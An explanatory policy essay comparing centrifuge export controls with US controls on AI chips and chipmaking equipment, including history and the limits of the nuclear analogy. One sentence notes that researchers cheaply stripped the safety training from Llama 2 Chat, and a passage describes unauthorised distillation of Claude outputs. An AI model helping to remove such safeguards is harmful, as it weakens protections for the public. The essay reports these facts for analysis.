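# Export controls on specialised inputs: centrifuge materials and machines compared with AI chips

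## Centrifuges, AI chips and how export controls work

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Most trade needs no permission. The laws cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons-related uses. Governments use the controls mainly to stop another country from building something, or to slow it down. They are supply-side controls, meaning that they limit what a buyer can obtain without changing what the buyer wants.

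Governments have tried for decades to slow the spread of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactor fuel or bombs, by controlling a few of the materials and machines used to make them. In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the equipment used to make them. The reasoning behind both sets of controls is much the same. If a capability depends on an input that few suppliers can provide, those suppliers have some say over who gets the capability. Whether that holds in practice depends on the input, and steel alloys are very different from computer chips.

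### The gas centrifuge

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in mass. Only the lighter one, uranium-235, readily sustains a chain reaction, and it makes up less than one per cent of the total. A gas centrifuge raises that share. Uranium in gas form enters a thin-walled cylinder, the rotor, which spins very fast in a vacuum. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and the machine draws off two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer. A plant links many machines together to enrich the uranium further. Most power reactors need uranium with up to about 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons need around 90 per cent, but the same kind of machine can produce both. Outsiders therefore rely on safeguards, the inspections and bookkeeping by which the International Atomic Energy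 Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

A centrifuge rotor separates better when it spins faster, but the speed also puts more load on its wall. A heavier wall adds to that load, so designers look for materials that are strong for their weight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Export Controls and Physical Security Standards* (2014), a US rule that lists centrifuge parts, defines the rotating ones partly by their strong, light materials. Such materials include carbon fibre and maraging steel, a very strong alloy also used in aerospace and tooling. The rotor must also be balanced, because it shakes if its mass is slightly off-centre, and at high speed the shaking can wreck the machine. Manufacturers correct this with balancing machines, which makers of turbines and electric motors also use. The stationary parts are less demanding, and the Commission describes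 a number of them as neither difficult to make nor made of unusual materials.

### The AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design accelerators but do not manufacture them. Their engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software and send the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns with light; extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. Other machines deposit material, etch it away, implant ions, and heat, clean and measure the disc. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls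 to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software.

The processor also needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and that memory companies make separately. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit and tests it. Server makers then mount the units on boards, and a data centre operator wires thousands of them together and provides electricity and cooling. Customers usually reach the finished system over a network, so a company can use an accelerator in another country without importing one. US rules now apply to some part of each stage, from the design software to the data centre. The nuclear lists likewise cover raw materials, factory machines and finished parts.

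### From list entry to penalty

An export control normally begins with a list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of exporting states that agrees common rules for nuclear-related trade, maintains two lists for nuclear goods. The trigger list covers items made especially for nuclear use, such as finished centrifuge rotors, and is so named because exporting one of them triggers a demand for safeguards in the receiving country. The dual-use list covers industrial goods that could help a nuclear programme but have many other customers. It first appeared in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992), published on behalf of 27 governments, with entries for maraging steel, strong fibres and balancing machines.

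Neither list is law until a government writes it into its own rules. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses items made especially for nuclear use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, handles most dual-use goods and keeps the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Revisions and Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) reworded dozens of entries on that list to follow the NSG's text more closely. AI accelerators are also on the list, but their entry was not based on an international text. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) described the new chip control as unilateral and committed the agency to replacing it if a group of supplier states adopted a common one.

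Suppose Carrow Machines, a fictional small manufacturer in Ohio, gets an order for a balancing machine from a firm that repairs turbines in a country outside the NSG. Carrow's engineer compares the machine with the list entry, which describes it by technical characteristics. The 1992 list covers second-hand goods as well as new ones. If the machine matches the entry, Carrow needs a licence on nuclear grounds, which it would not need for a buyer in an NSG country.

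Carrow applies for the licence and encloses an end-use statement. Under the guidelines the IAEA circulated, before the exporting government agrees to the sale, it should obtain a statement from the end user of what the machine is for and where it will stand. It should also obtain an explicit assurance that neither the machine nor any replica of it will be used for a nuclear explosive or a nuclear plant outside safeguards. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the exporting government should also secure the right to approve any transfer of the machine to a third country. A dishonest buyer can sign all of this, but the signed documents still give officials a specific claim to check and something to hold against the buyer later.

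The officials then consider whether a turbine repair shop needs a machine like this one, whether its country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear work, and whether the buyer has made clandestine purchases or diverted an earlier shipment. The 1992 guidelines list these considerations but leave the decision to the exporting government. An approval also covers the minimum know-how the buyer needs to install, run and repair the machine.

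Now suppose that Carrow's machine falls just short of the list entry. No entry on the nuclear list then requires a licence, and most such sales go ahead. The exception is the catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, of a forbidden end use. Section 744.2 of the US export regulations is the catch-all for nuclear end uses. If the buyer writes to ask whether the machine can handle centrifuge rotors, Carrow needs a licence. Carrow could not avoid this by leaving the letter unopened, because US rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The 1992 guidelines had no catch-all, only a reminder that each supplier could apply them to further items. The NSG added a catch-all in 2004.

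A catch-all control depends on what the exporter can find out, which is a serious weakness where civilian and military buyers are hard to tell apart. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2022 that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries had created this problem. It therefore required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of the most advanced chips in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for.

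If Carrow ships without a required licence, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the Commerce Department's rules, allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and prison terms of up to 20 years. Carrow could also face civil fines and lose the right to export. A foreign buyer is harder to prosecute, so the usual sanction is to cut off its supplies. US officials may ask to visit the buyer to see the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced a policy for buyers whose governments stall these visits. After 60 days of delay, the buyer goes on the Unverified List. After a further 60-day process, it can be moved to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods they could otherwise buy freely.

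### The same steps for a crate of accelerators

Exporting AI accelerators to China follows the same basic procedure. Whether a chip falls under the list entry depends on its measured performance, chiefly a figure called total processing performance (TPP). Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the licence requirement has also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, so an exporter must check where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters as well as where the chips are going.

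Many AI accelerators are made in Asia and may never enter the United States. US law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to foreign-made goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended US controls to specified foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any amount of American-made circuitry, if the exporter knows that the equipment is bound for China or certain other countries.

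Officials also judge the two kinds of application differently. In Carrow's case they look for a forbidden use, whereas the chip rules are meant to limit what China as a whole can buy and build, so even a buyer with an entirely civilian purpose may be refused. From October 2022 most applications to send these chips to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refused unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for direct exports of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, provided the exporter makes several certifications.

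Some of the certifications resemble an end-use statement. The receiving site must screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from logging in, and the applicant must list remote users from eight named places, including China. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips match the application. Other certifications have no counterpart in the nuclear guidelines. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that it will ship no more than half as many units of the product to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. In 1992, by contrast, the governments behind the nuclear list wrote of the need to take non-proliferation assurances out of commercial competition.

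Remote use of chips prompted a further rule in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any country if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later. The rule is an end-use control rather than a catch-all, because it covers only chips already on the list.

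A rule can also remain in the regulations without being enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have created a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The agency announced within months that it would not enforce the scheme but, according to Morrison Foerster, did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026. The table therefore has three entries for this rule.

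| Date | Regime | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Centrifuges | The United States, West Germany and the Netherlands place centrifuge research under secrecy |
| 1974 | Centrifuges | The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporting states, publishes the first trigger list |
| 1978 | Centrifuges | The IAEA publishes the NSG's first guidelines, with a trigger list |
| July 1992 | Centrifuges | The IAEA publishes the first dual-use list |
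| 7 October 2022 | Chips | The Bureau of Industry and Security announces controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| 17 October 2023 | Chips | The Bureau of Industry and Security revises the chip criteria and widens the range of destinations |
| 2 December 2024 | Chips | The Bureau of Industry and Security adds high-bandwidth memory and further equipment and software |
| 13 January 2025 | Chips | The AI Diffusion framework of the Bureau of Industry and Security takes effect |
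| May 2025 | Chips | The agency announces that it will not enforce the framework |
| 15 January 2026 | Chips | The Bureau of Industry and Security moves some chip exports to China to case-by-case review |
| 19 November 2026 | Chips | The remote-access rule takes effect and removes most of the AI Diffusion framework |

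## What makes an input a chokepoint

A licence requirement lets officials refuse a sale, but a refusal hurts the buyer only if nobody else will sell the same thing or a close substitute. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who studies economic coercion, used coal as an example in Japan SPOTLIGHT (2023). If Australia stopped selling coal to China, Chinese businesses would be angry about paying more, but they would find coal elsewhere. A global bank that loses access to dollar clearing, the system through which banks settle payments in dollars, has no alternative and can no longer operate as a global bank.

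An input is a chokepoint if a buyer needs it and a few suppliers can effectively withhold it. People also use the word loosely for any narrow part of a supply chain, including parts that no government could use to cut off a buyer.

A bottleneck is an input that is scarce for everyone. The Dwarkesh Podcast's introduction to a 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive described the supply chain for advanced chips as "ever more bottlenecked". In a shortage like that, American customers wait too, and the shortage ends once factories expand. A chokepoint can exist without a shortage, since officials could stop Carrow Machines, the fictional manufacturer in Ohio, from exporting a balancing machine even if it had a warehouse full of them. An input can also be both. While accelerators are scarce, a chip sold to China may be one that an American customer does not get, which is the reason for the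 certification that Chinese sales will not delay American orders.

A monopolist may have strong reasons to keep selling. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put Nvidia's share of the market for data centre GPUs, the main kind of AI accelerator, at over 90 per cent. Yet after the controls of October 2022, Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers with slightly weaker chips (Allen, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that these were nearly as good for training AI models and widened the controls a year later. A foreign monopolist is even harder to control because it answers to a different government. Ball (2025) told Congress that the United States had struggled to align its equipment controls with those of allies whose companies hold near-monopolies on certain machines.

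Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argued more generally that a state can exploit a hub in an economic network if it has authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. The state can cut adversaries off from the hub (the chokepoint effect) or collect information from what passes through it (the panopticon effect). The United States and its allies can do both in financial messaging. In internet communications, the United States can oblige companies to hand over information, but it has no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off.

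A purchase attempt can also reveal a programme, even if nobody can block the sale and the supplier fills the order. Arshad Pervez's attempt to buy maraging steel for Pakistan in the 1980s became a warning when the American steelmaker reported it. Dozens of companies may sell such a good, but an attempt can still be detected if the company approached reports it. An input that is useless as a chokepoint can therefore still be worth listing.

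### Six conditions

The argument for controlling an input depends on six conditions:

1. Knowledge alone does not suffice, and the buyer needs a physical input.
2. No good substitute exists.
3. Exporters and officials can tell the item from ordinary trade.
4. The suppliers are few and act together.
5. The buyer needs too much of it for the purchases to pass unnoticed.
6. The buyer cannot make it at home within the time that matters.

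*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) identifies three assumptions behind international technology controls: that governments can know whom to target, control the transfer of technology across borders and define the items. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, publishes its *Control Lists* along with the criteria for choosing items. According to the summary in *Wassenaar Arrangement* on Kris Yotam's wiki, these criteria include whether the item is available outside the member states and whether members can specify it clearly and control its export effectively. None of these criteria directly addresses how much a buyer needs or how long home production would take.

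Export controls can block an activity only if it requires physical goods as well as knowledge. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. An algorithm costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a chip can do only so much computing at once and its holder can cut off everyone else's access. Training a leading AI model meets the condition because it takes thousands of chips. Using an already trained model meets it only in part, because the model is a file, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training it did. Modifying a trained model can be cheaper still. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released publicly, with one GPU and $200.

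An export control is only a nuisance if the buyer has a good substitute, but how good the substitute has to be depends on the buyer. A government that wants a few bombs may accept a material that doubles its costs, while a company competing to sell AI services may not. In chipmaking, older DUV immersion lithography machines are an imperfect substitute for EUV machines. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), controls have kept EUV machines out of China. The Chinese foundry SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have responded by acquiring and repurposing DUV machines. Huawei's output is still a fraction of what the American-led industry makes.

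If exporters cannot distinguish a controlled item from ordinary goods, officials must either let most sales through or hold up many harmless ones. AI accelerators are relatively easy to distinguish. Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022 data centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Controlling how the chips are used after the sale is harder than recognising them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls also depend on someone being able to verify the end use, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls do not provide these abilities. The remote-access rule of November 2026 added a licence requirement for some of that renting, but someone still has to identify the customers.

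When suppliers are numerous or divided, a buyer refused by one can turn to another, and the refusing country loses the business without gaining any security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each dual-use good on the nuclear list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three companies. That is a large advantage for chip controls, but even a few companies can be under the jurisdiction of several governments. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to expand its chip alliance with the Netherlands and Japan to include Germany, for optical systems, and South Korea, for high-bandwidth memory.

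The quantity a buyer needs matters because some goods get past every export control. If a buyer needs only a few units, one successful smuggler can defeat the control, but a buyer who needs tens of thousands has to evade it repeatedly. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training and running advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips, and Belfield projected that the largest training run possible by 2030 would take tens of millions. Specialised models can need much less computing: AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth as much as GPT-4. A buyer who substitutes weaker chips needs more of them, and larger numbers are harder to hide.

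If a buyer learns to make the input itself, the control no longer works and the former supplier has a new competitor. The physicist Scott Kemp has studied countries that built centrifuges largely by themselves, and his work suggests that controls can fail this way. EUV lithography looks harder to reproduce because it took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Controls may give a buyer more reason to try, but reducing dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment was already official Chinese policy before the United States restricted chip sales to the telecommunications firm ZTE in April 2018, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

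The "time that matters" also depends on when the important advances in AI are expected. An issue brief by ICLE, an American law and economics centre, sets out the sceptics' argument that if those advances are ten or more years away, China will probably have its own chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue. The controls look much better if the advances are expected sooner. Some people who doubt chip controls favour tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which is consistent if they think the equipment would take longer to copy.

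### Prevention, delay and warning

An input can fail some of these conditions and still be worth controlling, depending on whether the aim is prevention, delay or warning. Prevention means the buyer never gets the capability. Delay means the buyer gets it later, or gets less of it for a while. Warning means outsiders learn of the programme in time to respond in other ways, such as through diplomacy or inspections.

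| Condition | Prevention | Delay | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical input needed | Essential | Essential | Essential, or there is no order to notice |
| No good substitute | Essential | A slower or costlier substitute is tolerable | Matters if the buyer could switch to unremarkable goods |
| Distinct from ordinary trade | Essential | Some mistakes are tolerable | Essential |
| Few suppliers, acting together | All must refuse | Most must refuse | Those approached must report, but need not refuse |
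| Large amount needed | Essential, because some will leak | Leaks must stay small beside the need | One recognisable order can be enough |
| No home production | Indefinitely | For as long as the delay is useful | The signal fades as imports stop |

Much of the disagreement over whether chip controls work is about whether to judge them on preventing China from making AI chips or on delaying it. Huawei makes AI chips, so the controls have failed to prevent production, but they have done better at delaying it. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* concludes that the equipment controls have significantly set back China's chipmaking.

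The value of a delay depends on how the time is used. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe export controls as giving a country time before competitors catch up, which it might use to extend its lead or win market share. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner instead argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, in which society can prepare its defences. That argument counts against trying to restrict a capability permanently, but it gives a modest delay some value.

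Warning can conflict with the other two aims. A buyer who expects a refusal may stop asking openly, and officials then lose the information that the request would have given them. A centrifuge programme may be secret, so a single odd order can reveal that it exists. China is already known to be building AI data centres, but chip records could reveal how much computing power a particular company or country has. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international chip registry partly for this reason.

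### Whether a chip is like uranium or like a centrifuge

Writers on AI governance often borrow from nuclear policy, but they do not all draw the comparison in the same way. Sastry and colleagues give two versions in their appendix on uranium. Their diagram compares chips to uranium. Miners and processors turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into low- or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues concede that this is inexact, because chips do the processing and data is the material processed. On that view, a chip is like a centrifuge and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

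In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare computing power to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, includes their plan among several that apply the non-proliferation approach of controlling physical inputs to AI. The comparison is appealing because every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, and inspectors have decades of practice in accounting for it.

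The footnote's version describes the machinery better, and extending it gives a fuller set of pairs.

| Role | Uranium enrichment | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Uranium | Data |
| Machine that does the work | Centrifuge | Accelerator |
| Plant | Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Special input inside the machine | Maraging steel, carbon fibre | High-bandwidth memory |
| Factory equipment for making the machine | Balancing machine | Lithography machine |
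| What comes out | Enriched uranium | Trained model |

Maraging steel is one step upstream of the centrifuge, just as memory and lithography machines are one step upstream of the accelerator. Memory is therefore a closer match for the steel than the chip or the lithography machine, because both memory and steel become part of the finished unit. A lithography machine is more like a centrifuge maker's balancing machine, which stays in the factory.

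Governments restricted maraging steel to hinder countries that were trying to build their own centrifuges. That history bears most directly on the memory and equipment controls, which are meant to hinder China from building its own accelerators. It is a much poorer guide to the effects of banning sales of the accelerators themselves. The nuclear counterpart is a ban on selling finished centrifuges, which have never had the kind of open mass market that Nvidia's chips have, with resellers, second-hand stock and rental by the hour.

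Controls on AI chips and controls on the equipment used to make them also depend on each other. A country that can import all the accelerators it wants has little immediate need for a lithography machine, and one that can make good accelerators has little need to import them. Restricting only the chips or only the equipment is therefore less effective than restricting both.

The worst mismatch is in the last row of the table. A kilogram of enriched uranium is in one place at a time and an inspector can weigh it, but a trained model can be copied to a thousand places within a day. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Bomb designs can leak too, but a country with the design still has to obtain the material. Someone with the weights already has the finished product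 and needs only enough hardware to run it.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear framework on three grounds. AI has uses across the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not. AI also has no input that a group of suppliers can keep from others, as they can with plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, Horowitz and Kahn argue, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, the dominance of today's suppliers is temporary, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

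The argument about inputs is strong against the comparison with fissile material and weaker against the comparison with centrifuges. Enriched uranium is hard to get largely because enrichment is hard, and a country that builds centrifuges can produce its own. Maraging steel and balancing machines were never as hard to get as plutonium, but governments controlled them in the hope of gaining time. By Belfield's count of manufacturers, parts of the chip supply chain are much easier to restrict than those goods. But because the centrifuge controls were meant to gain time, they support more modest hopes for chip controls than the restrictions on plutonium would.

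If AI becomes more useful with every additional chip, that partly favours controls, because limiting a rival to half the chips it wanted achieves something even if the rival never runs out. By contrast, a country with half the centrifuges it wanted could still produce enough material for a first bomb, only later. But when value rises gradually, there is no obvious point at which to call the policy a success or stop tightening it.

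Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept the main premise of hardware controls. They write that both technologies need finite physical inputs and that few actors have enough computing power to build advanced models, but they see no other important similarities. AI has no line between civilian and military use, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The industry is also spread across private companies, which built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Once a developer releases a model, very little can stop it from spreading. Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into agreed limits on behaviour, such as a joint statement by the United States and China agreeing to limit the use of AI in influence operations.

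Civilian and military uses are harder to separate for centrifuges than for nuclear technology in general. Klyman and Piliero have in mind countries that run reactors on imported fuel and agree not to enrich, where the distinction is clear. A country that enriches its own fuel already has machines that could make weapons material, which is much closer to the problem they describe in AI. Their objection about released models is harder to answer. Hardware controls can limit who trains the next model and how widely someone can run the current one, but they cannot recall a model that has already been released.

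Hatz argues that comparing nuclear technology with AI can be useful even if the two are not alike. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history, and finds that many use it for purposes other than copying policies. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe precisely how the AI case differs. Some cite the early plans for international control of atomic energy to show that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. Others look for failures to avoid. Hatz also argues that it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy succeeded for a reason that does not hold for AI.

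That is a fair answer to critics who merely list differences, but it is weaker as evidence that the comparison has led anyone to better policy. Hatz selected works that set out to draw nuclear lessons for AI, so it is unsurprising that they found some. The review also describes how these works use the analogy but does not test whether their conclusions were right.

Many methods for tracking nuclear material rely on its radioactivity, which also helps to detect it at ports. Chips aren't radioactive, so a buyer who needs a large quantity of them is harder to detect than one who needs a lot of uranium. Tracking chips requires other methods, and Sastry and colleagues suggest unique identifiers, tamper-proofing, inspections and satellite images of data centres.

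## Why governments turned from secrecy to materials and machines

The first of the six conditions is that knowledge alone is not enough. But American officials worried about centrifuges first tried to control the knowledge rather than the goods. In 1960 they persuaded their allies to keep new centrifuge research secret. Much of the older research was already public, so they also needed a way to stop other countries from using it.

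### How centrifuge knowledge spread

The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, tried centrifuges and gave up on them, partly because the trial machines kept breaking down. The Soviet Union did better after the war with the help of captured scientists, including the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe. Zippe and his colleagues developed a simpler centrifuge that ran reliably. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) that it relied on solutions to a few engineering problems, not on a secret as such.

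The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956. Early in 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran the American nuclear programme, brought him to Washington, where he gave a full briefing on the Soviet work. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), the AEC then recruited him to reproduce the machine at the University of Virginia. He worked there from 1958 to 1960.

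Most of Zippe's work in Virginia was unclassified. His contract with Degussa, a West German company, provided for a free exchange of results. American companies and British nuclear officials visited the laboratory, and the project's final report, dated July 1960, was open to anyone. According to Scott Kemp, a briefing for a senior British official led to Britain's own centrifuge programme. When the AEC decided to classify the research, Zippe lost the right to work on it because he was a foreigner, and he went back to Degussa.

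West German and Dutch scientists were also working in the open. Their governments wanted fuel for nuclear power stations without depending on American supplies, and had no obvious reason to hide a commercial project. They were also free to sell the machines. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes Brazil's attempt to buy three small centrifuges from a German firm in 1954. West Germany was still under Allied occupation, and the occupation authorities refused the sale at Washington's urging. After the occupation ended, the West Germans could decide for themselves, and Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later.

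### Four governments and one secret

In December 1959 the AEC's director of classification warned that an unfriendly country such as China might one day buy centrifuges on the open market. Two months later Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, concluded that a determined country could build a small enrichment plant in secret, and estimated how many years countries at different stages of industrial development would need.

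The AEC's staff responded in April 1960 with a proposal to classify the technology both in the United States and abroad. They did not expect this to be enough, because classification could limit the spread of only the latest advances. They also wanted safeguards on centrifuge exports and controls on the uranium trade, since a country that had read all the published research would still need centrifuges and uranium. Later that month the AEC asked the State Department to open talks on controlling centrifuge equipment and materials as well as the technology, which is roughly what the export lists later did.

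Secrecy in the United States alone would mainly have held back Americans. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) believed that West Germany had the most extensive centrifuge programme in the world, and one of its officials, Algie Wells, wrote that open German research could undo the effect of anything the AEC classified. The United States therefore needed West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their research too.

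Some American officials disliked the plan. Arthur Hartman, in the State Department's European bureau, predicted "terrible problems". West Germany had given up the right to nuclear weapons in 1954, and secret nuclear research would look like a breach of that promise. German companies might also suspect Washington of protecting its own sales of reactor fuel. Hartman preferred an internationally controlled plant, or research under Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, expected secrecy and export controls to work only for a while. He suggested flooding the market with cheap American fuel so that fewer countries would bother to enrich their own. This would have reduced demand for enrichment technology rather than restricting its supply. But, as Burr points out, McCone did not explain how cheap fuel would restrain a government that wanted a bomb.

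In July 1960 American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London, and found the West Germans more receptive than they had expected. But West Germany could not legally classify its research if the same research was unclassified in Britain or the Netherlands. Britain had already classified its own, but British officials doubted that secrecy would achieve much because so much was already in print. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, agreed that the Germans had published a great deal, but thought the practical know-how they had not released might matter most.

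Someone then leaked the talks to *Nucleonics Week*, a trade publication. In October, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make nuclear bombs, so the effort to keep centrifuges secret had drawn public attention to them. The West German government confirmed that month that it would classify its research and told reporters that the Americans had suggested it. The Dutch did the same in early 1961.

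The four governments never wrote their understanding down. Washington later tried to make it formal, but by 1965 the West Germans were strongly resisting, probably to keep their freedom of action. An AEC task force endorsed the arrangement in about January 1967, though it admitted that a country might still make significant progress using unclassified information. McCone had been little more optimistic in 1960, when he told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying".

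### Whether public knowledge was enough

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany later formed Urenco, a consortium that enriches uranium commercially. In the mid-1970s a Pakistani metallurgist, A. Q. Khan, stole centrifuge designs from its Dutch plant. Secrecy had slowed the spread of the newer designs for about 15 years, but one person with access was able to get around it.

To build a working plant from the stolen designs, Khan and his associates also had to buy dual-use equipment abroad through secret procurement networks. Arshad Pervez tried to buy maraging steel in the 1980s for the same reason. Pakistan's need for these foreign goods is the clearest evidence that centrifuges meet the first condition. Governments kept their secrecy rules, but the trigger lists of the 1970s and the dual-use list of 1992 gave them a second chance to stop a country that already had the designs.

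Khan's organisation later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea. His career is the main example for scholars who think theft, black markets and help from other governments explain most of the spread of nuclear weapons. Such help can include tacit skill, which people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. In a closed hearing in 1960, Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil was really incapable of copying the centrifuges it had bought. The AEC's director of classification said Brazil could not copy them, because the machines were hard to make and the Brazilians lacked the knowledge.

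Kemp took the opposite view in 2017. He traced how workable centrifuge engineering reached the public, then followed nine countries that are not known to have sought a bomb straight away but became able to make one. He concluded that public information and basic technology had been enough, and that neither secrecy nor technology controls could reliably stop countries from gaining this ability. Some of the programmes were tiny. Australia's began with two people and had between three and six researchers for its first three years. Brazil eventually enriched uranium in its own centrifuges, though the AEC had thought Brazilian engineers incapable of copying three laboratory machines.

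Kemp makes a strong case that theft was not necessary. But he studied countries that had succeeded, so we cannot learn from his nine cases how many others read the same publications and failed. The effect of reading is also hard to separate from that of outside help. Kemp notes that Brazil's later design looks very similar to one a group of engineers had shared with Iraq. The value of outside help is hard to judge even where nobody doubts that it happened. Some writers think Khan gave Iran a head start, but Kemp doubts the help was worth much.

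On either view, a country needs physical goods as well as knowledge to enrich uranium. The two views differ on how specialised those goods must be. If Kemp is right, a small team of competent engineers can manage with fairly ordinary goods, so the first condition holds but is of little use to the people who write export lists. If tacit skill and foreign equipment matter more, refusing to export a machine may delay a programme considerably.

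### Copying a model

Knowledge about AI is at least as hard to contain. Researchers publish many of their methods, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. A rival without the weights can still imitate a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to questions. Supporters of hardware controls focus on chips because nobody can copy a chip in these ways.

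Distillation has many ordinary uses, and OpenAI sells tools for it. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a typical academic project. In 2024 researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The dispute between Washington and Beijing is over distillation done on a much larger scale and without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

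A customer who buys answers from an AI model also gets training material, whereas a customer learns nothing about building centrifuges from buying Urenco's enriched uranium. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. One researcher estimated that these exchanges totalled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek, one of the three companies, used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples in one stage of training its R1 model.

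Distillation weakens chip controls because American hardware produces the answers, which leaves the Chinese developer's own scarce chips free for other work. It is only a partial substitute for chips, since the developer still has to train and run the new model. According to a White House memorandum quoted by Asia Times, models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

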